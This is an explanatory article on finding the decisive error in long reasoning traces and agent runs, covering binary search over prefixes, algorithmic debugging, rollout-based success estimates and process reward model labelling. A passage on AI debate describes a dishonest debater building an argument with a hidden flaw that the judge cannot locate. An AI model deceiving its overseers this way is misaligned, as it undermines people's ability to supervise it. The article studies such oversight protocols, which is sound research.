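# Self-correction in long reasoning traces and the search for the decisive error

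## Reasoning traces and three meanings of “where it went wrong”

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long derivation before it answers, including checks, revisions and alternative attempts. The full text of this derivation is its reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. On competition mathematics, a trace can run to hundreds of sentences. The model makes mistakes and catches some of them, gives up on one approach and tries another, and sometimes reaches a correct answer despite a false statement it never corrected. When the final answer is wrong, people want to know where the derivation failed, but "where" can mean at least three things, and papers differ in which one they mean.

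Researchers divide a trace into steps, usually sentences or short paragraphs. A prefix is the part of the trace from its start up to a given step. Reflection is text in which the model re-examines earlier work, whether or not it changes anything. Backtracking means dropping a line of work and resuming from an earlier point. Some papers define backtracking more broadly. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) includes retracting a tentative conclusion or redoing a derivation, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes correcting a single calculation. Counts of backtracking from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

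### A small example

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The right answer is 33. Here is an invented trace that gets it wrong:

1. Multiples of 4 up to 100: there are 24.
2. Wait, 4 × 25 = 100, so there are 25.
3. Multiples of 6: 6 × 16 = 96, so there are 16.
4. A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24, and there are 4 of those.
5. That gives 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
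6. Quick check up to 24: 6 multiples of 4, 4 multiples of 6, only 24 is in both, so 9. The method works.
7. The answer is 37.

Step 2 is a reflection that corrects an error. The mistake in step 4 is not corrected. Numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12, of which there are 8, so the correct answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The 37 in step 5 is a candidate answer, an answer that appears inside the trace before the final one. Step 6 is also a reflection, but it repeats the mistake from step 4 instead of correcting it. The number 12 is in both lists too.

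### Three different steps

The first false step is the earliest step that contains a false statement, whether or not a later step corrects it. In the example, it is step 1. Finding it takes only a careful reader who knows the mathematics.

The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the wrong final answer into a right one. The definition comes from work on agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. *CORRECT* (2025) formally defines it for teams of agents as the earliest step in a failed run whose replacement with a correct alternative would make the run succeed.

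Applying this definition requires deciding what happens to the rest of the run after the replacement. If the rest stays word for word the same, correcting step 4 does not fix the answer, because step 5 still subtracts 4. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the rest of the run goes correctly. Taken literally, that is too broad. If step 1 is corrected and everything after it goes right, the answer is 33, so a mistake that the model repaired one line later would count as decisive. The paper's annotators clearly did not read the definition that way, since they set repaired mistakes aside. The workable reading is to correct the step, redo whatever depends on it, and leave independent mistakes in place. On that reading, step 4 is decisive and step 1 is not. The word "earliest" matters too, because a correct check in step 6 would also have fixed the answer.

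The point of no return is the step after which the model no longer recovers. It depends on the model's tendencies as well as on the text. Researchers estimate it with rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. The share of rollouts that end correctly estimates the prefix's success probability, and the point of no return is where this probability falls close to zero and stays there. In the example, a model that has written step 5 might still list a few common multiples and find the 12. After writing in step 6 that the method is sound, it may never check it again. If so, the point of no return is step 6, two steps after the decisive one.

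Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured such a gap in coding agents. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs and looked for the earliest point at which they could certify, with 95% confidence, a success probability below 15%. This point came a median of 6 steps after the step with the largest drop in success probability. They call the step with the largest drop "decisive", but this definition differs from the counterfactual one above and may pick a different step. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, provide suggestive evidence for mathematics. They cut failed traces on a 2026 American high-school contest at ten evenly spaced places and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces they display, the success rate is high from the early prefixes, then drops sharply and stays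 low.

Other definitions add more candidates for where a run went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define the origin of a failure as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the end, which excludes slips that are later repaired. In 37 of 88 failed agent runs, the origin came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. A language model labelled the origins, so some of the disagreement may be noise. But the two labels also differ in meaning, since a failure can remain avoidable for a while after an early fault.

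An error can become visible at yet another step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a step can look plausible given the steps before it and become suspicious only through its consequences. For example, a hurried reader may accept step 4 because 4 × 6 = 24, and object only at step 6, on seeing that 12 is in both lists. A checker who reports the first step that looks wrong would then report step 6.

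### False steps that do no harm

The first false step so often differs from the decisive step because a false step can leave the answer untouched. There are several ways for this to happen:

- The model repairs the error before the final answer, as in step 2 above.
- The error sits in work that the answer does not use: the model starts listing the numbers by hand, leaves out 28, abandons the list and counts by formula.
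- The error is a side remark: while counting multiples of 4, the model mentions that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13).
- The requested answer happens to be insensitive to the error: if the question were only whether the count is odd or even, the false 37 would give the same reply as the true 33.

Real traces contain the same things. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chemistry trace in which the model puts the mass of an ethoxy group at 31, writes "wait", recalculates and gets the correct 45.

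Harmless errors also occur in failed runs, where they make the cause harder to find. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed agent runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run, and in each run one was the critical error that caused the failure. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205 (61.9%). Another 22 (6.6%) stayed uncorrected but had no effect. In one of these, the agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the count. The remaining 104 (31.4%) persisted into the outcome, though the annotators did not trace the failure to them. The first mistake in a failed run may therefore well be one that the agent later fixed.

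"Harmless" here refers only to the answer. Repairing an error still uses text, and an agent or model with a fixed budget can run out. Qi and colleagues therefore keep an error as a candidate for the decisive error if the agent needed more than half of the run to correct it.

### Why people look for the step

The most practical reason is that traces are long. Lee and colleagues split traces into units of a sentence or less, and the open reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged about 456 units per trace on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. Agent logs can be far longer. In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. A reviewer with many failures to examine needs a pointer to the right paragraph, or a way to find it without reading everything. Binary search is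 the obvious candidate if its assumptions hold. It tests the prefix that ends at the midpoint, discards half of the trace, and repeats on what remains.

Fixing a failure also requires knowing its cause, and acting on the wrong step can be worse than doing nothing. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a controller abandoned a run at a given step and started afresh with the remaining budget. Restarting at the step with the largest drop raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.56. Restarting at the "first mistake" identified by a language-model judge lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. Part of the loss came from judges that also flagged mistakes in runs that would have succeeded.

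The third use is training. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a trace, rather than only its final answer. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempted solutions or as a reward in further training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains that step labels help by showing where a solution failed. A grader trained only on final answers has to infer the location, and on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere, another "wrong" label teaches it little. But someone has to decide which location to label, and the decision made in 2022 and 2023 still shapes the field.

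### Labelling up to the first error

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind studied grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or put the correct solution out of reach "without undoing that step". They then labelled every step before it correct and every step from it onwards incorrect. Their cleaned training data held 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels, about six per solution.

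Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, did something similar on harder competition problems and at a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the task ended at the first negative step, so the steps after it have no labels.

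They gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. The first was to keep the comparison fair with graders trained on final answers alone. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its location. Labels beyond the first mistake would have widened that advantage. The second reason was to limit the labelling work. Without an answer key, checking whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so locating it takes no extra work.

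Neither reason requires that everything after a mistake is wrong, but their scoring method leaves little room for repair. A solution's score is the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step scores, so one low step score makes the whole score low. This was sensible for the solutions they had in 2023, which came from a version of GPT-4 that they had fine-tuned to write one step per line, without reinforcement learning. Such solutions seldom return to an earlier line, so the first false step was usually also the decisive one, and the model was unlikely to recover after it. Because all three targets were at or near the same line, there was little need to distinguish them.

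These meanings began to refer to different steps after OpenAI's o1 in 2024, when developers trained reasoning models to produce much longer traces in which the model goes back over its own work. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affected existing process reward models. Three openly available ones judged whether solutions were correct. All the solutions ended in the correct answer, but some had no false steps and others contained an error that the model had corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The other two fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. A grader trained to reject a solution at its first false step will also reject one that was later repaired, so the labelling convention explains at least part of this drop. Under the paper's replacement convention, a step that builds on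 an earlier error is incorrect, while a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is correct.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older convention. It labels a prefix as erroneous if it contains any logical error, so every longer prefix is erroneous too. The paper applies this rule only to traces without self-correction. For traces with self-correction, it outlines but does not test an extension that represents the derivation as a graph of claims, deletes each claim the model retracts, and judges only the claims that remain.

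Their sketch depends on the difference between an error that the trace contains and a live error, which the current line of work still relies on. Every prefix of the example contains an error, because step 1 stays in the text. That error is live only until step 2. There is no live error after step 2 or step 3, but there is one again from step 4 on.

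## What binary search requires and what it returns when errors are repaired

Binary search finds a place in an ordered sequence by checking only a few of its members. Using it on a trace requires a yes-or-no test that sorts prefixes into good and bad. The first test considered here is for live errors. A prefix is bad if the current line of work depends on an error, and good otherwise. Prefix 8 is the prefix that ends at step 8, and prefix 0 is the problem alone.

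For a trace of n steps, the search runs as follows:

1. Set the left end at prefix 0, which must be good, and the right end at prefix n, which must be bad.
2. Test the prefix halfway between the two ends, rounding down.
3. If it is good, make it the new left end. If it is bad, make it the new right end.
4. Repeat from 2 until the ends are next to each other, then return the last step of the right-hand prefix.

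Programmers search software histories the same way. The version-control program Git stores a project as a series of saved changes, or commits, and its git bisect command finds the commit that introduced a bug by testing versions between a working one and a broken one.

Throughout the search, the left end is good and the right end is bad. This invariant holds at the start, and each end moves only to a prefix that has just tested the same way as that end. Each test halves the gap, so a trace of 1,024 steps takes 10 tests. Eventually the ends are neighbours, and a good prefix followed immediately by a bad one is a crossing. The search therefore always returns some crossing, whatever the pattern of good and bad in between. In *FReD*, Arya, Denniston and colleagues (2012) applied the method to the running time of a program and calculated that a full day at a billion statements a second would need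 46 tests.

If the property is monotone, a trace that turns bad never becomes good again, so there is only one crossing from good to bad to find. *BISCEPTER* (2026), a paper on bisecting large software systems, calls this the standard assumption of bisection, with every commit good before the transition and bad from it onwards. Without this assumption, a trace that starts good, ends bad and recovers k times along the way has k + 1 such crossings.

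Sometimes it does not matter which error the search returns. Arya and colleagues give the example of a program whose list should never hold more than a million entries. If the list exceeds that limit, shrinks below it, and then exceeds it again, both violations are bugs, and finding either is useful to the programmer.

Binary search also needs a good prefix at the start and a bad one at the end. If the final answer is right and no live error remains, prefix n is good and the search doesn't apply, even if the model made and fixed many mistakes along the way. If every prefix is good, the search keeps moving right and wrongly identifies the last step as the decisive error. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026), on security flaws that depend on timing, describes a tool that tests both ends first and stops unless they differ, whereas plain git bisect accepts the user's labels without testing them.

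### The same two errors, two verdicts

Here are two traces of 16 steps. In both, the model makes a mistake at step 4 and repairs it, then makes an unrelated mistake at step 12, which produces the wrong final answer.

| Trace | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes | Tests, in order | Step returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4–5, 12–16 | 0–3, 6–11 | 8 good, 12 bad, 10 good, 11 good | 12 |
| B | 4–8, 12–16 | 0–3, 9–11 | 8 bad, 4 bad, 2 good, 3 good | 4 |

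Traces A and B contain the same decisive error at the same step. They differ only in when the model repairs its first mistake, which is step 6 in trace A and step 9 in trace B. In trace B, prefix 8 is still bad because the repair comes later, so the search discards the right half of the trace, which contains the decisive step, and returns an error that the model had already fixed.

You can't tell from the results that a trace isn't monotone. The search only tests prefixes between its current ends, so every prefix that tests good lies to the left of every prefix that tests bad, just as in a monotone trace. In trace B, the search tests 4 of the 15 prefixes between its starting ends and assumes the results for the other 11.

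*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* points out that a bug's introduction, repair and reintroduction need separate searches, since each search looks for one transition. Each search also needs its own pair of ends. A second search of trace B would find step 12 if it started from prefix 9, 10 or 11, but nothing in the first search indicates that any of those is good. Confirming that step 12 is the last crossing requires testing every prefix from 12 to 15, because a good one among them would mean a later crossing.

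In software, binary search often returns an earlier crossing from passing to failing than the one the programmer needs. In *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems*, Bendík, Beneš and Černá (2017) studied 1,069 branches that ended in a failing version, drawn from 84 open-source projects, and looked up stored test results instead of running the tests. Binary search along a single path found the latest crossing, which is usually the one to fix, in 29% of cases. This figure probably overstates the problem for someone looking for one specific bug, because an automated build can fail for a different reason each time. The comparison with reasoning traces is still fair, because a derivation can also go wrong for a different reason each time.

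Bendík and colleagues add that git bisect finds some crossing even without monotonicity. On a single line of commits this follows from the invariant, but on a branching history it can fail. Couder (2009), in *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, gives an example in which a bug enters a project early, developers split off a second branch, and someone then fixes the bug only on the main branch. A user reports the latest main version as good and the latest version of the second branch as bad. A search that treats every ancestor of a good version as good will discard the shared history, including the commit that introduced the bug, and return the first commit on the second branch. That commit is not a crossing, because the version before it was already bad. Git therefore first tests the version where the branches split, and stops if it is bad.

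A user on Git's mailing list reported trouble with a branching history. In *Git bisect does not find commit introducing the bug*, Sixt (2017) replied that calling a version good implies that all its ancestors are good too. If one of them is bad, the assumptions fail and "anything can happen".

### Which property to test

If soundness is not monotone, binary search could use another property that is. Several exist, but they take a lot of work to test or mark the wrong place in the trace.

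| A prefix is bad if | Monotone? | What a test involves | What a crossing marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| it contains a false step | Yes | Checking every step so far | The first false step |
| its current line of work is unsound | No | Checking the results now in use | The start of one bad stretch |
| it and all longer prefixes are unsound | Yes | Checking everything from there to the end | The start of the last bad stretch |
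| success is no longer possible within the budget | Yes | Knowing every possible continuation | The last chance to succeed |

The property "contains a false step so far" is monotone because a false step stays in the text even after the model corrects it. Binary search can therefore find the first false step, but it saves no checking. If the first false step is step 9, any method has to check steps 1 to 8 to establish that nothing before it is wrong. Reading from the top checks those eight steps, then step 9, and stops. Binary search has to check the same nine steps and may check later ones as well.

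Binary search could save calls to a language model if one call judges a whole prefix. But the model has to process the entire prefix, and if it misses one error in a long one, the search goes to the wrong half. Quickly checking each step in isolation is not enough either. Wang and colleagues argue in their work on visible errors that the first step that looks wrong may not be where the error began.

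"The current line of work is sound" is much easier to judge. In the counting example, a checker at step 5 has to check whether 25, 16 and 4 are the right numbers to combine, and the 24 in step 1 no longer matters. But because this property ignores work the model has discarded, a repair changes it from false back to true, which makes it non-monotone.

The condition "bad from here to the end" restores monotonicity, because if every prefix from 8 onwards is unsound, so is every prefix from 9 onwards. In traces A and B, it changes from false to true only at step 12, the step we want. But testing it at prefix 8 means judging every prefix from 8 to 15, unless a good one turns up first. It is simpler to start at the end and test backwards until a prefix is good. In both traces that takes five tests, from prefix 15 down to prefix 11, but in a long trace with an early error it could take hundreds.

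The fourth property comes from *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), which trained small agents to carry out tasks on websites within a fixed budget of actions. The paper calls a task solvable at a given point if some sequence of actions within the remaining budget would complete it. Once lost, solvability never returns. If a winning sequence exists after step 9, then one also existed after step 8, consisting of the action the agent took at step 9 followed by that winning sequence. So if the task was solvable at the start and websites respond predictably, every failed run has exactly one first fatal step.

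The fatal step can come long after the mistake, however, because an agent with plenty of budget can go back and start again. Ishmam and Marino had two people mark the fatal step in 200 failed runs and compared their marks with the step a large "teacher" model had picked as the point of failure. The model's choice was earlier in 93% of runs and the same in the other 7%. When the annotators instead marked the start of a loop that the agent never escaped, so that the run was bad from there to the end, the model's choice was still early in about two thirds of runs and late in about 10%.

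Solvability is even less informative for a written derivation. A model can always write that everything so far was wrong and begin again, so with no limit on length, the problem is still solvable from any prefix that ends before the final answer. What the model tends to do matters more here than what it could do in principle. OmegaPRM and pivotal token search, two methods for producing training data, therefore split traces according to whether rollouts from a prefix still succeed.

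### Testing at regular intervals

Binary search goes wrong in trace B because its tests are too far apart and miss the good stretch from 9 to 11. Tests at regular intervals can avoid this if good and bad stretches have some minimum length.

If every bad stretch lasts at least L steps, testing prefixes L, 2L, 3L and so on cannot miss one, because any L consecutive prefixes include a multiple of L. The test before the first bad result was good, and the L − 1 prefixes between the two are too few to hold a whole bad stretch. The gap therefore contains exactly one change from good to bad, which ordinary binary search finds with about log2 L more tests. For a trace of n steps, the total is about n/L + log2 L. With 1,024 steps and L = 32, that is 32 + 5 = 37 tests, compared with 10 for plain binary search.

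This finds the first crossing. Finding the last one requires good stretches to last at least L steps, and the tests should run backwards from the end. The last good stretch then contains one of the tested prefixes, and there is only one crossing between that prefix and the next longer one tested. Bad stretches can be any length, which suits self-correcting traces well, since a slip that the model fixes a line later cannot make the search return the wrong step. With L = 3, both example traces take five tests. Prefixes 15 and 12 are bad, and 9, 10 and 11 are good, so the answer is step 12.

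Nobody knows L in advance, and a model may repair one mistake and make another in the next line. If L is too large, the search can fail silently, as plain binary search does. If L is 1, it tests everything. In practice, the spacing will probably depend on how many tests someone can run.

Bendík and colleagues' multiplying search needs no value for L. It also starts at the end, but doubles the gap between tests until one comes back good, then repeats the process inside the last gap. On trace B it tests 15, 13 and 9, then 12, 10 and 11, and returns step 12. It can still jump over a short good stretch, particularly one far from the end, so it isn't guaranteed to find the latest crossing, but it did so in 86% of their 1,069 cases. In theory, the number of tests grows at worst with the square of log n. In practice it ranged from 1 to 101, while plain binary search never needed more than 16. Multiplying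 search can need fewer tests than binary search when the error is close to the end of a long trace.

### Why repeating the tests does not help

Tests can also give the wrong result. A bug may appear only on some runs, and a language model may judge the same prefix good one time and bad the next. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* reports figures for Syzbot, an automated system that finds bugs in the Linux kernel. By March 2023, Syzbot's searches for the cause of a bug had returned a result that included the commit that caused it in 364 of 1,070 cases. In 80% of the failures, the first problem was unreliable reproduction of the bug or a mistake in sorting the reports.

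*Time Travel* (2025), which uses language models to help with git bisect, says that monotonicity rarely holds in practice, but the reasons it gives are mostly noise, such as flaky bugs and tests that vary from run to run. Noise is worth separating from real non-monotonicity because noisy binary search handles it well, by repeating tests and weighing the results.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes the standard model. Each of n coins in a row has its own unknown chance of landing heads, and the task is to find where this chance passes some threshold, such as one half. Here, each coin is a prefix and each flip is one noisy test. The obvious method is an ordinary binary search that flips each coin it checks enough times to be confident about it. A more efficient method starts by treating every position as equally likely, then repeatedly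 flips the coin that splits the probability roughly in half and shifts probability to the left or right depending on the result.

If every coin's probability of heads is at least 0.1 away from a threshold of one half, the leading term in the bound gives about 340 flips for 1,000 coins. Without noise, 10 tests would be enough, but the number of flips still grows only with the logarithm of the number of coins.

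All of this assumes that the coins are in order, with the chance of heads never falling from one coin to the next, which is the monotonicity assumption applied to probabilities. Repeating a test at prefix 8 of trace B will establish beyond doubt that prefix 8 is bad, but the decisive step may still come after it.

More accurate tests make the search more likely to return the wrong step. Suppose a checker misjudges any prefix 20% of the time, independently on each attempt. The search returns step 4 of trace B, the repaired error, only if all four tests are correct. With one attempt per test, this happens 41% of the time. A majority vote over five attempts per test raises this to 79%, and over fifteen attempts to 98%.

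Assigning a probability to every possible position of a single transition also cannot reveal that there were two. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* describes a tool, Git Bayesect, that stops when it has put 95% of the probability on one commit. It doesn't consider histories with two transitions, so it cannot identify one however many tests it runs.

### Searching by dependence instead of order

The order in which a model writes its steps is a poor guide to which steps the answer relies on. Algorithmic debugging, a different approach that Ehud Shapiro introduced for software in 1982, ignores order altogether. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how it works. The debugger records a faulty computation as a tree, with the final result at the root and, below each result, the smaller results that went into it. A person or another reliable source then judges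 whether particular results are correct.

The aim is to find a wrong result whose inputs are all correct, because that is where an error came in. The search starts at the root, which is wrong, and keeps moving down to a wrong result directly below for as long as there is one. Because the tree is finite, the search must stop at a wrong result with nothing wrong directly below it, so at least one always exists. Such a result corresponds to a crossing on a line.

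Shapiro's divide-and-query method speeds up the descent:

1. Pick the result whose subtree, meaning the result and everything below it, is closest to half the size of the remaining tree.
2. Ask whether the result is correct.
3. If it is wrong, keep only its subtree. If it is right, delete its subtree.
4. Repeat until one wrong result is left.

The search can safely narrow to a wrong result and everything below it, because a source of error always lies there. It can also safely delete a correct result, because the root is still wrong and so a source must remain elsewhere in the tree. Caballero and colleagues state both points as a proposition that depends only on the tree, not on when each result was computed.

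*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) shows a short session with a sorting program that turns the list [1, 3] into [3, 1]. The programmer confirms that the program sorts the one-item list [3] correctly, but rejects [3, 1] as the result of inserting 1 into [3]. Inserting 1 into an empty list correctly gives [1]. The fault can therefore be traced to the insertion rule, where a comparison sign points the wrong way, without the programmer looking at the code.

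The method works equally well on the counting example. The root of the tree is the answer, 37, and below it are the three numbers that produced it, which are 25 multiples of 4, 16 multiples of 6, and 4 numbers in both lists. The count of 4 depends on a fifth result, the claim that a number divisible by both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24. The first question in divide-and-query is about the count of 4, whose subtree has two results, and the reply is that it is wrong. The second is about the claim, which is also wrong and has nothing below it, so two questions are enough to find the decisive error. The incorrect 24 in step 1 never comes up because the answer does not use it. Errors that the model repairs or never uses are left out of the tree, however long they stayed uncorrected.

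The number of questions depends on the shape of the tree. Insa and Silva tested 28 programs, treating each result in turn as the faulty one. In the largest, with 4,619 results, divide-and-query needed about 12 questions on average, close to what binary search would need on a line of that length. Where one result depends directly on many others, each answer of "correct" may remove only one of them, so more questions are needed. Across all 28 programs, Shapiro's version asked questions about 15% of the results on average, against 51% for working through the tree from the bottom up. Insa and Silva reduced this to 13%, partly by no longer counting a result already known to be wrong when dividing the tree in half.

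A computer can record which results in a program feed into which, but for a reasoning trace someone has to work this out from the text, and a missing link can hide the error. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one attempt, an interactive tool that displays a trace as a network of dependent steps. In one case study, a participant with a 97-step trace clicked on the answer, followed the highlighted links back, and found a borrowing mistake in a subtraction that had led the model to impossible digits such as 10. She did not have to judge the steps in order, though this was one user with one trace.

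Some older work on dependence assumes that errors are never repaired. Francel and Rugaber (2013), in *Fault Localization Using Execution Traces*, build a graph of how values flow through a program, and state as a condition that faults "are not self correcting". They need this condition because they reason backwards from correct outputs, marking everything that fed into a correct output as correct too. In their own example, a program that multiplies two numbers when it should add them gives the correct output for 2 and 2, so the faulty multiplication would be marked as correct. Divide-and-query handles such coincidences better. It also discards everything below a correct result, including any errors that cancelled out, but it concludes only that the cause of this particular failure lies elsewhere.

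### When any crossing will do

Binary search also appears in research on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue opposite sides and a human or a simpler program judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, begins with a simple protocol. Debater A claims that a long program outputs 1 on a certain input, and debater B disagrees. A writes down the program's state halfway through the run. B picks which half to challenge, A writes down the state halfway through that half, and so on until only two neighbouring states remain. The judge then checks whether the program goes from one to the other in a single step.

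Whenever A is wrong, B can win by running the program and comparing states. B challenges the first half if A's halfway state is false and the second half if it is true. Either way, the challenged half starts from a true state and ends in a false one, which is the earlier invariant with true and false in place of good and bad. A's states need not be monotone, so they might go from true to false and back to true before the false ending. B's search still ends at a single step where A has claimed that a true state leads to a false one. The program would never take that step, so A's account of the run is invalid whether or not another invalid step comes later.

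The protocol depends on B being able to judge the halfway state. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that this often fails in ordinary arguments. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. In their example, an honest debater can prove that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to find out where a factor lies. A person with a failed trace can be in the same position, knowing from the answer key that something went wrong but unable to tell whether it had already happened by the middle. Several researchers have nevertheless asked language models to bisect failed agent runs and measured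 how often they identify the right step.

A wrong final answer already shows that a trace failed, so people search it to find the step that made the difference. A crossing may not be that step, even when there is only one. A third trace, C, also has 16 steps. The model makes a mistake at step 4 and an unrelated one at step 6, then repairs the first at step 9 but never the second. Some error is live from step 4 to the end, so soundness is monotone, and binary search correctly returns the only crossing, step 4. But correcting step 4 would not change the answer, because the mistake from step 6 would remain.

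*Who Broke the System?* (2026), on teams of agents, defines the decisive step in terms of correcting one action and rerunning everything after it. There may be no single step whose correction saves the run, for example if two separate mistakes would each have been enough to spoil the result. *FALAT* (2026), which follows dependencies through agent runs, allows for this by looking for a set of steps to correct together, and it checks its candidate at the end. A similar check would catch the errors in traces B and C, because the final answer is still wrong after step 4 is corrected and whatever depends on it is redone.

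## Rollouts: measuring whether a partial trace can still succeed

Estimating a prefix's chance of success with rollouts requires only knowing the correct answer, whereas judging whether the prefix is sound requires a person or model to follow the mathematics. If 6 of 8 rollouts from a prefix end correctly, its estimated success probability is 0.75. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it is made by random sampling.

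Developers turn the estimate into a training label for process reward models in two ways. They can use the estimate itself as a soft label, or assign a hard label that marks the prefix correct if at least one rollout succeeds and incorrect otherwise. The hard label makes sense if a model rarely reaches the right answer from incorrect reasoning, but models that check and revise their work do this more often.

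### OmegaPRM

Sampling rollouts at every step is expensive, though two early labelling methods, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, did exactly that. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, replaced the full sweep with a binary search, as part of a method they call OmegaPRM. Like Lightman and colleagues, they needed labels only up to the first error, so they searched for that:

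1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and cut it at the midpoint, step m.
2. Sample k rollouts from there. Let c_m be the share that end correctly.
3. If c_m > 0, treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If c_m = 0, search the first half.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

A binary search over a solution of M steps takes O(k log M) rollouts, where k is the number of rollouts per test, while testing every step takes O(kM). Luo and colleagues used 8 rollouts per test and aimed for 16 pieces per solution, so a search takes about 4 tests and 32 rollouts, instead of the 128 needed to test every piece.

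The OmegaPRM paper reports a 75-fold gain in efficiency: its method produced 15 million step labels with the same amount of compute that produced 200,000 with the step-by-step method. Binary search accounts for only a factor of about four. The rest presumably comes from storing every rollout in a tree and starting new searches from the ones that went wrong.

The method explicitly assumes "no false positives or negatives". A false positive is a prefix that contains an error but still yields a correct rollout, and a false negative is a sound prefix that yields no correct rollout. Luo and colleagues expected false positives on questions that are too easy for the model and false negatives on questions that are too hard, so they sampled 32 answers to each question beforehand and dropped the question if all were right or all were wrong.

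When a reward model trained on these labels weighted the votes among 64 solutions to each competition problem, the final answer was right 69.4% of the time, against 67.6% with PRM800K's human labels and 67.2% with a plain majority vote. But these scores don't measure how often the search found the right step. On a small test set of individual steps, a reward model trained on soft labels, which record the share of successful rollouts, was right 70.1% of the time. One trained on hard labels, which record only whether c_m > 0, was right 63.3% of the time, so the share contains useful information that hard labels leave out.

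Other developers still adopted the test. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), for example, used it on about 553,000 wrong solutions to problems that included images.

### What an unlimited number of rollouts would find

Suppose sampling were free, so that we knew each prefix's success probability exactly. Would binary search then work?

Once a partial trace's true probability of success reaches zero, it stays there, because any success open to a later prefix was also open to the earlier one. The same is true of solvability in web tasks. Mathematicians call such a value absorbing, and it makes "can still succeed" monotone, meaning that it can change from true to false but not back. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training reasoning models, treats zero the same way for single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes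 one at a time.

A true success probability of zero is guaranteed to stay zero only if the model that writes the rollouts has some chance of writing each next step in the trace. If a different model wrote the trace, or if the sampling settings exclude unlikely words, even a true zero, not just an estimated one, can be followed by a positive value.

Even when the condition holds, the crossing marks a point of no return, not the first incorrect step. It may come as late as the final answer or the length limit, because a model nearly always has some small chance of starting over.

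OmegaPRM returns earlier steps because it samples few rollouts. With 8 rollouts, a prefix has an even chance of passing when its success probability is about 8%. With 32, it has an even chance at about 2%. The number of rollouts therefore sets an implicit threshold on success probability, and raising it changes which step the search looks for as well as how reliably it finds that step.

### Why the success probability goes up as well as down

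Monotonicity no longer holds once the threshold is above zero. The success probability before the model writes its next step equals the average of the success probabilities after each step it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. This makes the success probability a martingale, so if some possible next steps lower it, others must raise it.

For example, suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of success and is about to choose between two methods with equal probability. One leads to a success probability of 0.9 and the other to 0.1, which average to 0.5. Among the traces that eventually fail, one in ten chose the better method and went wrong later. In those traces, the success probability rises to 0.9 before it falls to zero.

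Wang and colleagues describe the same movement with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each new token is evidence about whether the trace will succeed. In the example, the model chooses the better method in 90% of the traces that succeed and 10% of those that fail. Seeing that choice multiplies the odds of success by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9.

In one solution, their estimate of the success probability fell by 0.992 after the false claim that an equation's only solution is x = 0. In another, it rose by 0.430 after a sound step in a counting problem.

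The averaging rule holds across all the traces a model might write, but people search only the ones that failed. In those, the probability of success tends to fall because it has to end at zero. It can still drop below a threshold, recover and drop again within a single trace, in which case binary search returns only one of those drops.

### What eight rollouts can miss

Sampling also adds errors. A prefix passes OmegaPRM's test if at least one of its k rollouts succeeds. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p > 0, the prefix fails the test with probability (1 − p)^k, even though it can still succeed.

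| True success probability | Passes with 8 rollouts | Passes with 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | Nearly always |

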